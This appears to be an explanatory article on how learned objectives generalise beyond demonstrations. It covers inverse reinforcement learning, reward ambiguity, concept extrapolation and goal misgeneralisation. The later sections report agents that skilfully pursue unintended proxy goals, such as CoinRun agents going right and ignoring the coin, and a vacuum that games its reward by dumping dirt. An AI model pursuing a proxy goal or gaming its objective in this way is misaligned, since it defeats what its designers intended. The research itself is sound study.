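# Safe generalisation of a learned objective to situations outside its demonstrations

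## Acting on an inferred objective where no demonstration exists

Safe generalisation of a learned objective is the problem of getting an autonomous system to behave acceptably in situations that its training examples do not cover. Engineers often teach such systems by demonstration. A person drives a car or steers a robot arm, and a learning algorithm uses these recorded demonstrations to infer how the machine should act. The number of demonstrations is always finite. A delivery robot trained on a few hundred streets will eventually meet one with a burst water main, and it will have to act there without having been shown what to do.

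Demonstrations are popular because the alternatives have drawbacks. Nobody can write down in advance what a machine should do in every situation, and learning by trial and error can damage the machine or injure people nearby. A system that maximises a hand-written score for good behaviour may exploit it in ways the designer did not want, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down such a score for "driving well".

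### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of:

- a set of states, where a state s describes everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next;
- a set of actions a open to the system;
- a transition law T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
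- a reward function R(s, a), which scores taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. Following a policy from a starting state produces a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that sequence is the discounted sum of its rewards:

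G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

For a task that ends after a limited number of steps, γ can be 1, which makes the return a plain sum of rewards. Because transitions may be random, the same policy can earn different returns on different runs, so researchers normally compare policies by their expected return. Planning means computing a policy with a high expected return from a known reward function and transition law. Gammelli and colleagues call expected return a risk-neutral criterion, a useful warning that a policy with the best average return can still occasionally do something terrible.

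### Copying actions and inferring objectives

There are two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations. The simpler one, behavioural cloning, treats the task as ordinary prediction and uses no reward function. The engineer collects pairs of states and demonstrated actions, then trains a policy, such as a neural network, to match the demonstrator's actions as closely as possible.

A cloned policy still produces an action in a state unlike any in the data, because a neural network gives an output for every input, but training never checked that action. Abbeel and Ng used a baseline that repeats the expert's action in any state where it has observed the expert, and picks an action at random in every other state, where it has nothing to copy. A system can also reach unfamiliar states in an ordinary environment. A small error takes it slightly off the demonstrator's path, where the data are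 thinner and the next error is likely to be larger. Gammelli and colleagues describe how such errors compound until the system is in states the demonstrator never visited. Asking the demonstrator to label those states with correct actions helps, as long as the demonstrator is available and the states turn up in training.

The other approach is to infer the purpose behind the actions. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return under a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) gave the problem an early formal treatment. The inferred objective is the reward function that the learner attributes to the demonstrator. In a new setting, the system makes a new plan using this objective and the transition law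 that holds there.

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner must assume how the two are connected. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, review several such assumptions. The strictest is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. A looser one allows for mistakes and makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β is a positive number that is larger for more error-prone demonstrators. Bad actions are then possible, but their probability falls exponentially as their expected return decreases.

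A reward function is attractive because it can stay the same when the right actions change. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. A system that has inferred a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply that preference anywhere in the city. Copying an expert's exact path also fails in highway driving, because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng reported that their field was founded on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

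*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also argues that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function remains valid. The survey adds that if the new environment contains additional states, the reward function probably only has to be extended to them. That is much harder than it sounds, because it requires deciding how good or bad a new kind of state is, and the demonstrations may contain no information about that.

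Experiments give some reason for caution when acting on a learned reward outside its demonstrations. *BC-IRL* (2023) reports that researchers still poorly understood how well learned reward functions generalise. In its tests, leading methods of the time learned rewards that fitted the demonstrations too closely and gave little meaningful guidance about states outside them. A method that adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it better matches the demonstrations more than doubled the success rate in difficult generalisation tests, so the way a reward is learned makes a large difference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also identifies a limit in principle, concluding that none of the standard assumptions about demonstrators can guarantee transfer once the transition law or the discount factor changes.

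### Novel situations and rival objectives

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system met in training and those it meets in use, either in kind or in frequency. It is not always serious. For example, a robot trained on maps that are mostly dirt and then used on maps that are mostly grass faces a distribution shift, but it has evidence about both kinds of ground. A novel situation differs from those in the demonstrations in a way that matters to the choice of action. A flooded street would be novel, but a new arrangement of familiar streets normally would not, even though no demonstration matches it exactly.

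In a novel situation several objectives may fit everything the learner has seen and still recommend different actions. One way to keep track of them is to hold a probability for each. Before seeing any data the learner assigns a prior probability P(R) to every candidate reward function R. It then works out how likely the demonstrations D would be if R were the demonstrator's objective, and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

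P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

The result, P(R | D), is the posterior, which is the probability the learner assigns to each reward function after seeing the demonstrations. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. If two reward functions make the demonstrations equally likely, the data cannot distinguish between them, and their relative probability remains the same as in the prior.

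### A rover on flooded ground

The idea of testing a learned objective on unseen terrain comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They imagined an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to navigate dirt paths and grass lawns. She writes a reward function that favours quick routes that avoid grass where possible. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight into it. They proposed treating the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wanted rather than as the definition of what she wanted.

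A small variant that replaces Alice's reward function with demonstrations, and lava with water, can be worked through by hand. An operator steers a delivery rover across maps made of square cells of dirt or grass. Suppose the operator goes round a single grass cell when that takes two dirt cells, but drives across it when the way round would take four. A reward of −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell explains both choices. Rewards are negative because crossing any cell takes time, and the discount factor is 1. The reward for completing the delivery is the same on every route, so it can be left out.

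The rover now receives a map with flooded ground. For any route,

return = −1 × (dirt cells) − 3 × (grass cells) + f × (flooded cells)

where f is the reward for entering a flooded cell. In every demonstration the number of flooded cells was zero, so f made no difference to any return and the operator's choices carry no information about it. Consider three candidates. Under reward function A, flooded ground is worth −1 per cell, as though the water were a harmless puddle. Under B it is worth −3, about as much of a nuisance as grass. Under C it is worth −50, which would make sense if water ruins the parcel or the motor. All three fit the demonstrations equally well.

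The new map offers a short route with two dirt cells and two flooded ones, and a long route with seven dirt cells.

| Reward function | Flooded cell | Return of short route | Return of long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −4 | −7 | Short |
| B | −3 | −8 | −7 | Long |
| C | −50 | −102 | −7 | Long |

Behavioural cloning offers no principled answer on this map, because the operator never faced such a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning offers three answers. If A is correct, the long route scores 3 points less than the best route, but if C is correct, the short route scores 95 points less.

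A posterior over A, B and C does not settle the matter without a rule for using it. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into those that pick any reward function that fits, those that guard against the worst case, and those that average. Picking A sends the rover through the water. An average over three equally probable candidates gives the short route an expected return of −38, so the long one wins easily. But the average depends on the probabilities. Write P(B) and P(C) for the probabilities of B and C. The short route then has the higher expected return exactly when

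4 × P(B) + 98 × P(C) < 3.

If B is ruled out, the rover should take the short route whenever the probability of C is below about 3.1 per cent. The rover cannot learn from demonstrations on dirt and grass whether the true probability is 1 per cent or 10, so the figure comes from the prior, and a neutral prior is hard to find. Lazzati and Metelli show that one natural candidate, which gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1, favours some demonstrated policies over others before any data are observed.

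The example is also easier than it could be, because the rover's sensors recognise flooded ground as a separate terrain. Alice's robot, in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, has no category for lava. Its classifier gives lava a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the planning step does not mark that reward as less trustworthy than the others.

### What a claim of safety has to specify

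The word "safe" is too vague on its own. One person might call the long route safe, another might call a rover safe if it stops at the water's edge and waits, and both could be right. Anyone who claims that a system extrapolates safely therefore has to answer four questions.

1. Safe by what standard? The rover might have to take the route its operator would prefer, or do only things the operator might have done, or merely never enter a cell that could destroy it.
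2. Over which situations? A claim about all maps of dirt and grass is much weaker than one about maps with any terrain whatever.
3. With what strength? The claim might hold always, with high probability, or on average.
4. On what assumptions? Most arguments need the demonstrator to be competent, the sensors to work, and the true objective to be among the candidates.

The third question is easy to underrate. Suppose C is correct, and a rover makes this same delivery a hundred times, taking the long route 99 times and the flooded one once. Its average return is −7.95, less than one point below the best possible, so an average-case standard could well pass it even though it drove into the water. The phrase "with high probability" is also ambiguous. The probability may be over the random sampling of demonstrations or over what happens on each later run, and a guarantee about the sampling does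 not imply one about each run.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* expresses such claims in the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". *Trustworthy AI* (2020) uses a similar form, E, M ⊨ P, meaning that a system M in an environment E has the property P, and includes E to make the assumptions explicit. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives a small example in which a robot searches for a person on a grid. If the robot's sensors and motors work correctly and the person stays still, the robot eventually finds the person. An automatic theorem prover confirmed this for a three-by-three grid.

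The survey lists two ways a system with such a proof can still go wrong. The first is that φ, the condition the proof assumes, is false in the real world. For example, if every cell is dirt or grass, we can prove that a rover planning with reward function A always takes the operator's preferred route, because A, B and C agree on all such maps. If a cell floods, the condition is false, so the proof is still correct but no longer applies.

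The second error is that the system satisfies ψ but still behaves badly. If ψ requires only that the route from depot to customer cross the fewest cells, the rover satisfies it by driving through the water. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. They add that no proof can rule out this sort of error, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

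The first kind of failure is easier to address through engineering. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends design methods that extract the assumptions a system relies on, ideally the weakest that still guarantee the requirement, in a form that software can monitor while the system runs. The rover's software could monitor the assumption that every cell is dirt or grass if it had a sensor that could detect other terrain, but it could not monitor the assumption that the operator's objective is A, B or C, because no instrument measures that.

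Abbeel and Ng proved a theorem that shows what a full set of answers looks like. Their standard is the demonstrator's own performance: the learned policy must achieve an expected return no more than ε below the demonstrator's, measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward function. The situations are those of the decision process in which the demonstrations took place. The strength is a probability of at least 1 − δ over the sampling of demonstrations, and the promise concerns expected return only. As for assumptions, the reward must be a weighted sum of k known features with weights of limited size, and the learner must be able to plan well. The theorem then says that m demonstrations are enough if

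m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

Their grid-world experiment had 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, so returns could not exceed 100. The formula gives about ten million demonstrations for a shortfall of at most 1 with 95 per cent confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the bound is sufficient but not necessary, but the figure supports Russell and colleagues' complaint that guarantees from statistical learning theory tend to need prohibitively large samples.

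In any case, more data would not help the rover. The theorem only requires the learned policy to accumulate the same features, on average, as the demonstrator, so it works without identifying the true reward function. On the maps where the operator drove, a rover that crosses the same amounts of dirt and grass as the operator earns the same return under A, B and C. On the flooded map, the rover has no record of the operator to match.

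## Why demonstrations do not settle what to do in new situations

Demonstrations do not settle what a system should do in a new situation, for two reasons that more demonstrations of the same kind would not resolve. First, many objectives can fit the same behaviour, so a learner can reproduce every demonstration and still have the wrong objective. Second, the concepts that make up an objective can stop applying in a new situation, and then even the demonstrator may not know what the objective requires.

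### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

The argument for the first gap runs as follows:

1. The learner's only evidence about the objective is the demonstrator's behaviour in certain situations.
2. Several objectives predict exactly that behaviour.
3. At least two of these objectives recommend different actions in a new situation.
4. Therefore the evidence does not settle which action to take there.

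Premise 3 matters as much as premise 2. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that a learner often does not need to find the one true reward function, because ambiguity is harmless when all the candidates lead to the same decision. The ambiguity among the rover's three candidates was harmless in this way on ordinary maps of dirt and grass.

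The classic argument for premise 2 goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, this is always a possible answer, because every policy then has the same return and is therefore optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another, which gives a positive reward for each action the demonstrator chose and zero for every other action. It explains the behaviour perfectly but provides no guidance for a state where the demonstrator never acted.

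To break ties among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell's method picks the one that most sharply separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. But the tie-breaking rule comes from the method's designers, and it doesn't help the rover decide what to do about water.

### A shaped reward that fails in a new environment

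Other rivals to the true reward look much more reasonable than zero. Potential shaping is a recipe for producing them. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with the number 0 for terminal states, where an episode ends. Then change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential shaping adds reward when the system enters a state with high potential and subtracts it when the system leaves. Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts in s₀ loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, it is the only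 change that does so without further assumptions about the decision process.

A small example shows how this can mislead a learner. A system starts in state s with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 and leads to state x. Action b earns 0 and leads to state y. One step after x or y the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Now let the potential be 10 at y and 0 everywhere else, and write the shaped reward for each state and action:

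- in s, action a earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1;
- in s, action b earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9;
- in y, the final step earns 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10.

The 10 points lost at y come one step later, so they count for 9, and the total for b is still 0. Then the environment changes so that b also leads to x.

| Environment | Action | True total | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: b leads to y | a | 1 | 1 |
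| Original: b leads to y | b | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Changed: b leads to x | a | 1 | 1 |
| Changed: b leads to x | b | 0 | 9 |

A learner with the shaped reward now chooses b and earns nothing under the true reward. A penalty at y used to offset the 9 points, but the system no longer goes to y. No test in the original environment could have revealed the problem. Even a demonstrator who sometimes errs would pick a about 73 per cent of the time there under either reward.

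The shaped reward isn't absurd either. A shortcut that saves time but ends at a toll would look just like this, and if the toll were removed, the shortcut would be the right choice. The learner is wrong here only because the example stipulates which reward is true.

A learner that keeps a separate reward for each destination, rather than attaching the reward to the action alone, can still go wrong. The shaping formula gives b no advance for arriving in x, but this learner has never seen b lead to x, so the demonstrations place no limit on the reward it assigns to that step. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For the true reward, any two transition laws, and any values chosen for the actions whose outcomes differ between the two laws, some reward function is indistinguishable from the true one under the first law and has exactly those expected values under the second.

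### What behaviour does identify

Cao and colleagues worked out how much remains open when the observer has perfect information. They consider a demonstrator who maximises expected return plus β times the entropy of the policy, where entropy measures how random its choices are. Such a demonstrator favours good actions but gives every action some probability. Suppose the observer knows the policy π exactly, along with the transition law, the discount factor and β. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

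R(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed policy, where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The first term comes from the behaviour. The other two are potential shaping, with v free to take any values at all.

Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy's action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, leaving n unknowns in the reward. On a grid of 36 cells with four moves, a reward has 144 numbers, perfect knowledge of the policy supplies 108, and 36 remain free. Behaviour does not distinguish the immediate reward of an action from the value of the future it leads to. Someone who prefers action a to action b may like a itself, or may prefer the state that a leads to.

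An optimal demonstrator reveals even less, because the observer learns which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues find that the reward is effectively unconstrained in states such a demonstrator never visits, except that moves into those states must not be attractive enough to change the observed behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main result to much more general sets of states and actions. With the starting conditions and transition law fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to steps the demonstrator has no chance of taking.

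These limits hold even with infinite data, so overcoming them takes a different kind of evidence, such as observations of the same demonstrator in several environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if they differ sufficiently in their transition laws or discount factors. In the example above, the demonstrator would still prefer a after the change. The shaped reward fails to predict this, so the learner could discard that reward. But if the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the policies can lead to large errors in the reward. The method also adds no information about states that the demonstrator cannot reach in either environment.

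Another option is to have a person compare two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of stretches of any length can identify the reward of every step that is possible in the environment. Their proof assumes that the person errs more often when the two stretches are closer in value, according to a known formula. If the person never errs, the comparisons reveal only which stretches are better, not by how much. In either case, the comparisons do not constrain the reward of steps that are impossible in training.

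### How much a learner must know before it can transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how precisely demonstrations must determine the reward to meet a demanding standard of generalisation. Inverse reinforcement learning meets this standard if all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations lead to the same optimal behaviour under every new transition law and constraint in a given set. When that set contains all transition laws within some distance of the original, however small, and every possible level of the constraints, the standard is met if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant. Adding a constant does not change the optimal behaviour because their decision processes never end, so every policy receives the same extra reward.

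The theorem requires that the demonstrator be optimal for some reward the learner considers, that the constraints leave some room for choice, and that the demonstrator value randomness enough to give every action some chance of being chosen. But if the learner considers all possible rewards and there is more than one state, the method never generalises in this sense, because potential shaping leaves one free number per state and generalisation allows only one in total.

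Constraints add to the problem because they can hide how strongly a demonstrator prefers an action. In one of the paper's examples, a demonstrator would choose the second of two actions 88 per cent of the time, but a rule caps it at 75 per cent. The observed 75 per cent fits the true reward and any larger reward for that action. Similarly, if a driver always travels at exactly the speed limit, the data don't show how fast they would go if the limit rose.

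This standard is strict because it requires identical behaviour under every nearby law, and a learner with a slightly wrong reward may do well under most of them. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that transfer usually fails.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also describe how to resolve this ambiguity by restricting the rewards that the learner may consider. If each one is a weighted sum of chosen features, and no such sum can reproduce potential shaping or the costs in the constraints, the demonstrations identify the true reward exactly. In the two-action example, requiring that x and y themselves earn nothing would be enough, since this excludes the −10 at y. For a known transition law, a designer can calculate whether the features meet the condition, but not whether the true reward is a sum of those features. If there really is a toll at y, the restriction excludes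 the true reward.

### When the demonstrator may be irrational

So far the observer has known how the demonstrator's choices depend on the objective. But people forget things, misjudge distances and act on habit, so a learner may have to infer how they plan as well as what their goals are. A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Observed behaviour depends on both the planner and the reward, and the learner has to separate their effects.

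Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone cannot do this. Take the operator who steers the rover round small patches of grass. The sensible account is that the operator somewhat dislikes crossing grass and plans fairly well. But the following accounts predict the same driving:

- a perfect planner whose only reward is for making exactly the moves that the operator makes;
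- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces these moves, in which case the reward could be anything;
- a perverse planner that always picks the worst action by its own reward, combined with a reward that penalises the operator's moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann's central result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do, does not rule out the three strange accounts. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A few extra lines turn a program for the operator's policy into any of the strange accounts, so none of them is much longer than the policy. A program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also becomes a program for the policy with one more line, which applies the planner to the reward, so no account can be much shorter than the policy. The strange accounts are therefore about as simple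 as an explanation can be. The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to describe both what the operator wants and how the operator's planning falls short.

"About as simple" means longer by at most a fixed number of lines, and that number depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account is shortest, but they would then be building into the language the assumption about human nature that simplicity was supposed to replace.

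A designer can assume that people are roughly rational, since nobody believes that the operator is trying to fail and doing it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the learner needs an assumption of this kind, and they stress that observation alone cannot supply it.

Such an assumption rules out the perverse planner, and a good model of human error lets the learner get information from mistakes, since people make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. However, it does not rule out potential shaping. The shaped reward in the two-action example fits a demonstrator who errs according to the standard formula, so a learner with a correct model of human error could still choose b.

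The assumption also has to be right in detail. Cao and colleagues take β as known. Using the wrong β everywhere only rescales all the rewards, so the best action stays the same. But people are careful about some choices and careless about others. Suppose the operator prefers one route to another by 2 points but is distracted, so β is 2. The operator then takes the better route about 73 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 concludes that the preference is worth only 1 point, and gives it too little weight against things the operator chose with care.

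The assumed form of the demonstrator's randomness matters too. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that a demonstrator who values entropy chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time when the reward gap is 2, and an observer can work out the gap from that figure. If the preference for randomness is instead based on squared probabilities, the demonstrator always chooses the better action when the gap is 1 or more, so the observer cannot tell a gap of 2 from a gap of 200. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely either perfectly optimal or random in just the way the standard formula requires.

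Psychologists can learn about human error from tasks in which they already know the goal, for instance by paying participants for correct answers. This is a sensible source of evidence, although it assumes that the participants want the money. The evidence makes some assumptions about planners much more credible than others, but it comes from outside the demonstrations.

### When the objective's concepts stop applying

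The second gap remains even if the learner has found the right objective. Objectives contain concepts, such as "grass" or "human", which work well as long as the properties people associate with them occur together. In the operator's demonstrations, every grass cell was both slow to cross and a living lawn that wheels could damage, so "avoid grass where possible" covered both concerns. Then the rover reaches a sports ground with artificial turf, which is slow to cross but not alive. Whether the turf counts as grass depends on why the operator avoided grass, and the operator may never have separated the two reasons.

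Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for this breakdown of an objective's concepts in a new setting. He describes it in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast. He calls the repair "concept extrapolation", which means extending the old concept to the new setting. A car in a new colour is obviously still a car, but a revolution in physics may leave nobody sure what an old concept refers to.

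Armstrong's main example is a system that learns from videos of happy people, which are given a high reward, and perhaps videos of sad people, which are given a lower one. The designers want it to make humans happy. But the objective "make videos of happy humans" also fits the training data perfectly, because the system has seen only videos. A system powerful enough to produce such videos in bulk could satisfy that objective while ignoring whether humans are happy.

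He believes the intended objective would nevertheless be fairly easy to find. A system with a good model of the world would know that real people are behind the videos, and their happiness explains the data far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He adds that he has not proved this. The claim is compatible with his earlier result about simplicity, since it only puts the intended objective on a shortlist. Dealing with the other candidates still requires something else, such as human feedback or a policy that does tolerably well on a cautious mix of the candidates.

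Listing the possible meanings of an objective in advance is difficult, because the designer would have to know which features will stop occurring together in new situations. Armstrong describes a test in which each image shows a handwritten digit above another copy of the same digit, and a program learns to label the images as zeros or ones. People see two features that could justify the label, the top digit and the bottom one, but every stroke of every digit could also justify it, so there are hundreds. If the program is later given many images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but other images could separate left halves from right halves instead.

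### Whether a correct extrapolation always exists

In some cases there is clearly a right way to extend a concept. Energy in Newton's physics is not quite the same as energy in relativity, but Armstrong said on AXRP that there is a definite continuity between them. Temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in physics, although the prediction that a rock will sink in a pond has survived. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that he still talks about air and can recognise it every day. Armstrong asked whether the word would apply on another planet.

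Physics may be a misleadingly easy case. Armstrong suggests that its concepts extend well because the old ones approximated an underlying reality that turned out to be simple. He doubts that people's judgements similarly rest on a single well-defined set of human values. Legal equality, for example, grew out of many scattered and sometimes conflicting feelings about fairness. People starting again from those feelings might well arrive at a different principle that worked equally well.

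It is also unclear what would make an extrapolation correct. Armstrong observes that judging whether a value has extended well is itself a value judgement, which also has to extend to the new setting. He concludes that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. As an encouraging precedent, he cites the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The precedent is weakened by the fact that people today judge that path by the values it produced, and they would probably approve of whatever values they had ended up with.

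Filan raised a more radical difficulty. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, gets longer almost every day, so almost every day is new in at least one respect. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. The evidence fits "always wants a high balance" and "wants a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards" equally well. Compromise between the two objectives is impossible, because they are exact opposites once the blockchain reaches that length.

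Armstrong responds by ignoring such reversals unless there is some sign of them. A person who intended to stop wanting money on a certain date would probably have mentioned it or made preparations. This is sensible, and scientists do the same when they assume that copper will conduct electricity next year. He also concedes that human judgement decides which changes are relevant. Nobody thinks that the length of a blockchain alters what a person wants from a bank account, but a system that has only the data has no reason to treat a change in that length differently from an event that matters a great deal.

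In science, a wrong prediction about copper shows up in the next experiment. By contrast, a rover that misjudges how its operator feels about a parcel getting wet sees the same wet parcel whether or not the operator minds. It can ask, but then it has to assume that the operator understands the question and that the answer reflects what the operator wants.

### The assumption behind a claim of safety

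Anyone who claims that a system will act safely beyond its demonstrations therefore needs at least one assumption that the demonstrations do not supply. It may concern the form of the reward, the way people make mistakes, or which features of a new setting matter. Such an assumption can be very well founded, as when an engineer keeps the rover out of floods because they know that water destroys its motor.

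On the flooded map, the long route is better for the rover only if the penalty for each flooded cell is more than 2.5 points. The engineer can defend that assumption with facts about motors and the price of parcels, but not with the operator's driving.

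## Safety as pursuing the intended goal

Even if the engineer trains the rover with a correct reward function, including the right penalty for flooded ground, the policy may behave as though it had some other goal, because several goals can lead to the same behaviour on the training maps. One way to address this problem is to say that a system extrapolates safely if whatever competence it has in a novel situation still serves the intended goal.

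A rover is trained on maps where customers always live at the end of the street. When it meets a flooded street, it passes if it finds another way to the customer and fails if it drives skilfully to the end of the street instead. A test of driving skill would not distinguish the two outcomes, because the rover drives well in both.

### Failures of competence and failures of goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a system does not behave capably in the new situation, as when a rover that has never encountered ice spins its wheels on it. In a malign failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, the system behaves capably but pursues an objective that nobody intended, as when the rover crosses the ice without trouble and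 delivers to the wrong house.

Goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a failure of capability. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue that a capable system can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. But an accident can do more harm than the competent pursuit of a wrong goal. A rover that loses control on ice may hit a pedestrian, while one that has learned the wrong goal may leave a parcel a short walk from the right house.

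Under the definition above, an incompetent failure can count as safe, because the system is not competently pursuing the wrong goal. That seems reasonable for a rover that stalls in an empty field, but not for one that skids across a busy junction. Anyone who adopts this definition therefore needs a separate limit on the harm that incompetence can cause.

The two failures can also be hard to tell apart. If the camera software labels water as dirt, the rover will drive smoothly into a flood. An engineer could call this a fault of perception, but the rover behaves exactly like one that recognises water and has no reason to avoid it.

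Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that uses only behaviour to compare two explanations of a system's path. One is that the system was heading for some goal, with a prior probability for each possible goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and the goal-directed explanation makes the observed paths more probable on average. The researchers checked the test on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. The goal-directed explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a path that led straight to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose.

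### The CoinRun experiments

Langosco and colleagues also gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, worth 10, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained a neural network on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places.

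The network still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward function was correct, since it rewarded only the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Another experiment clarified which proxy goal the network had learned. The researchers made the end wall permeable, so that a player heading for the wall could stop there and one heading right could continue. The player went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so an engineer who inspected only the critic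 would have misjudged what the system would do.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the network miss it far less often, and more variation helped further. But the designers already knew which feature to vary, because they had built the game around it.

### Which proxy goal a system learns

Designers often cannot tell in advance which proxy a system will learn. In another of the 2022 experiments, researchers trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the network to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training data are consistent with either goal.

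In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of the agents again with another object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

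The choices were orderly, although nothing in training required them to be. For each agent, Brown and Young used some of the pairs to fit a score for each object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. About 90 per cent of these predictions were correct. This suggests that when agents of this kind meet unfamiliar objects, they tend to pursue something like a stable goal rather than act at random, so their failures are more likely to be malign.

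These agents usually preferred shape to colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so there seems to be no general rule about which feature agents will prefer. The order of training also mattered. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the new goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents developed a stronger preference for it and a weaker one for the new feature.

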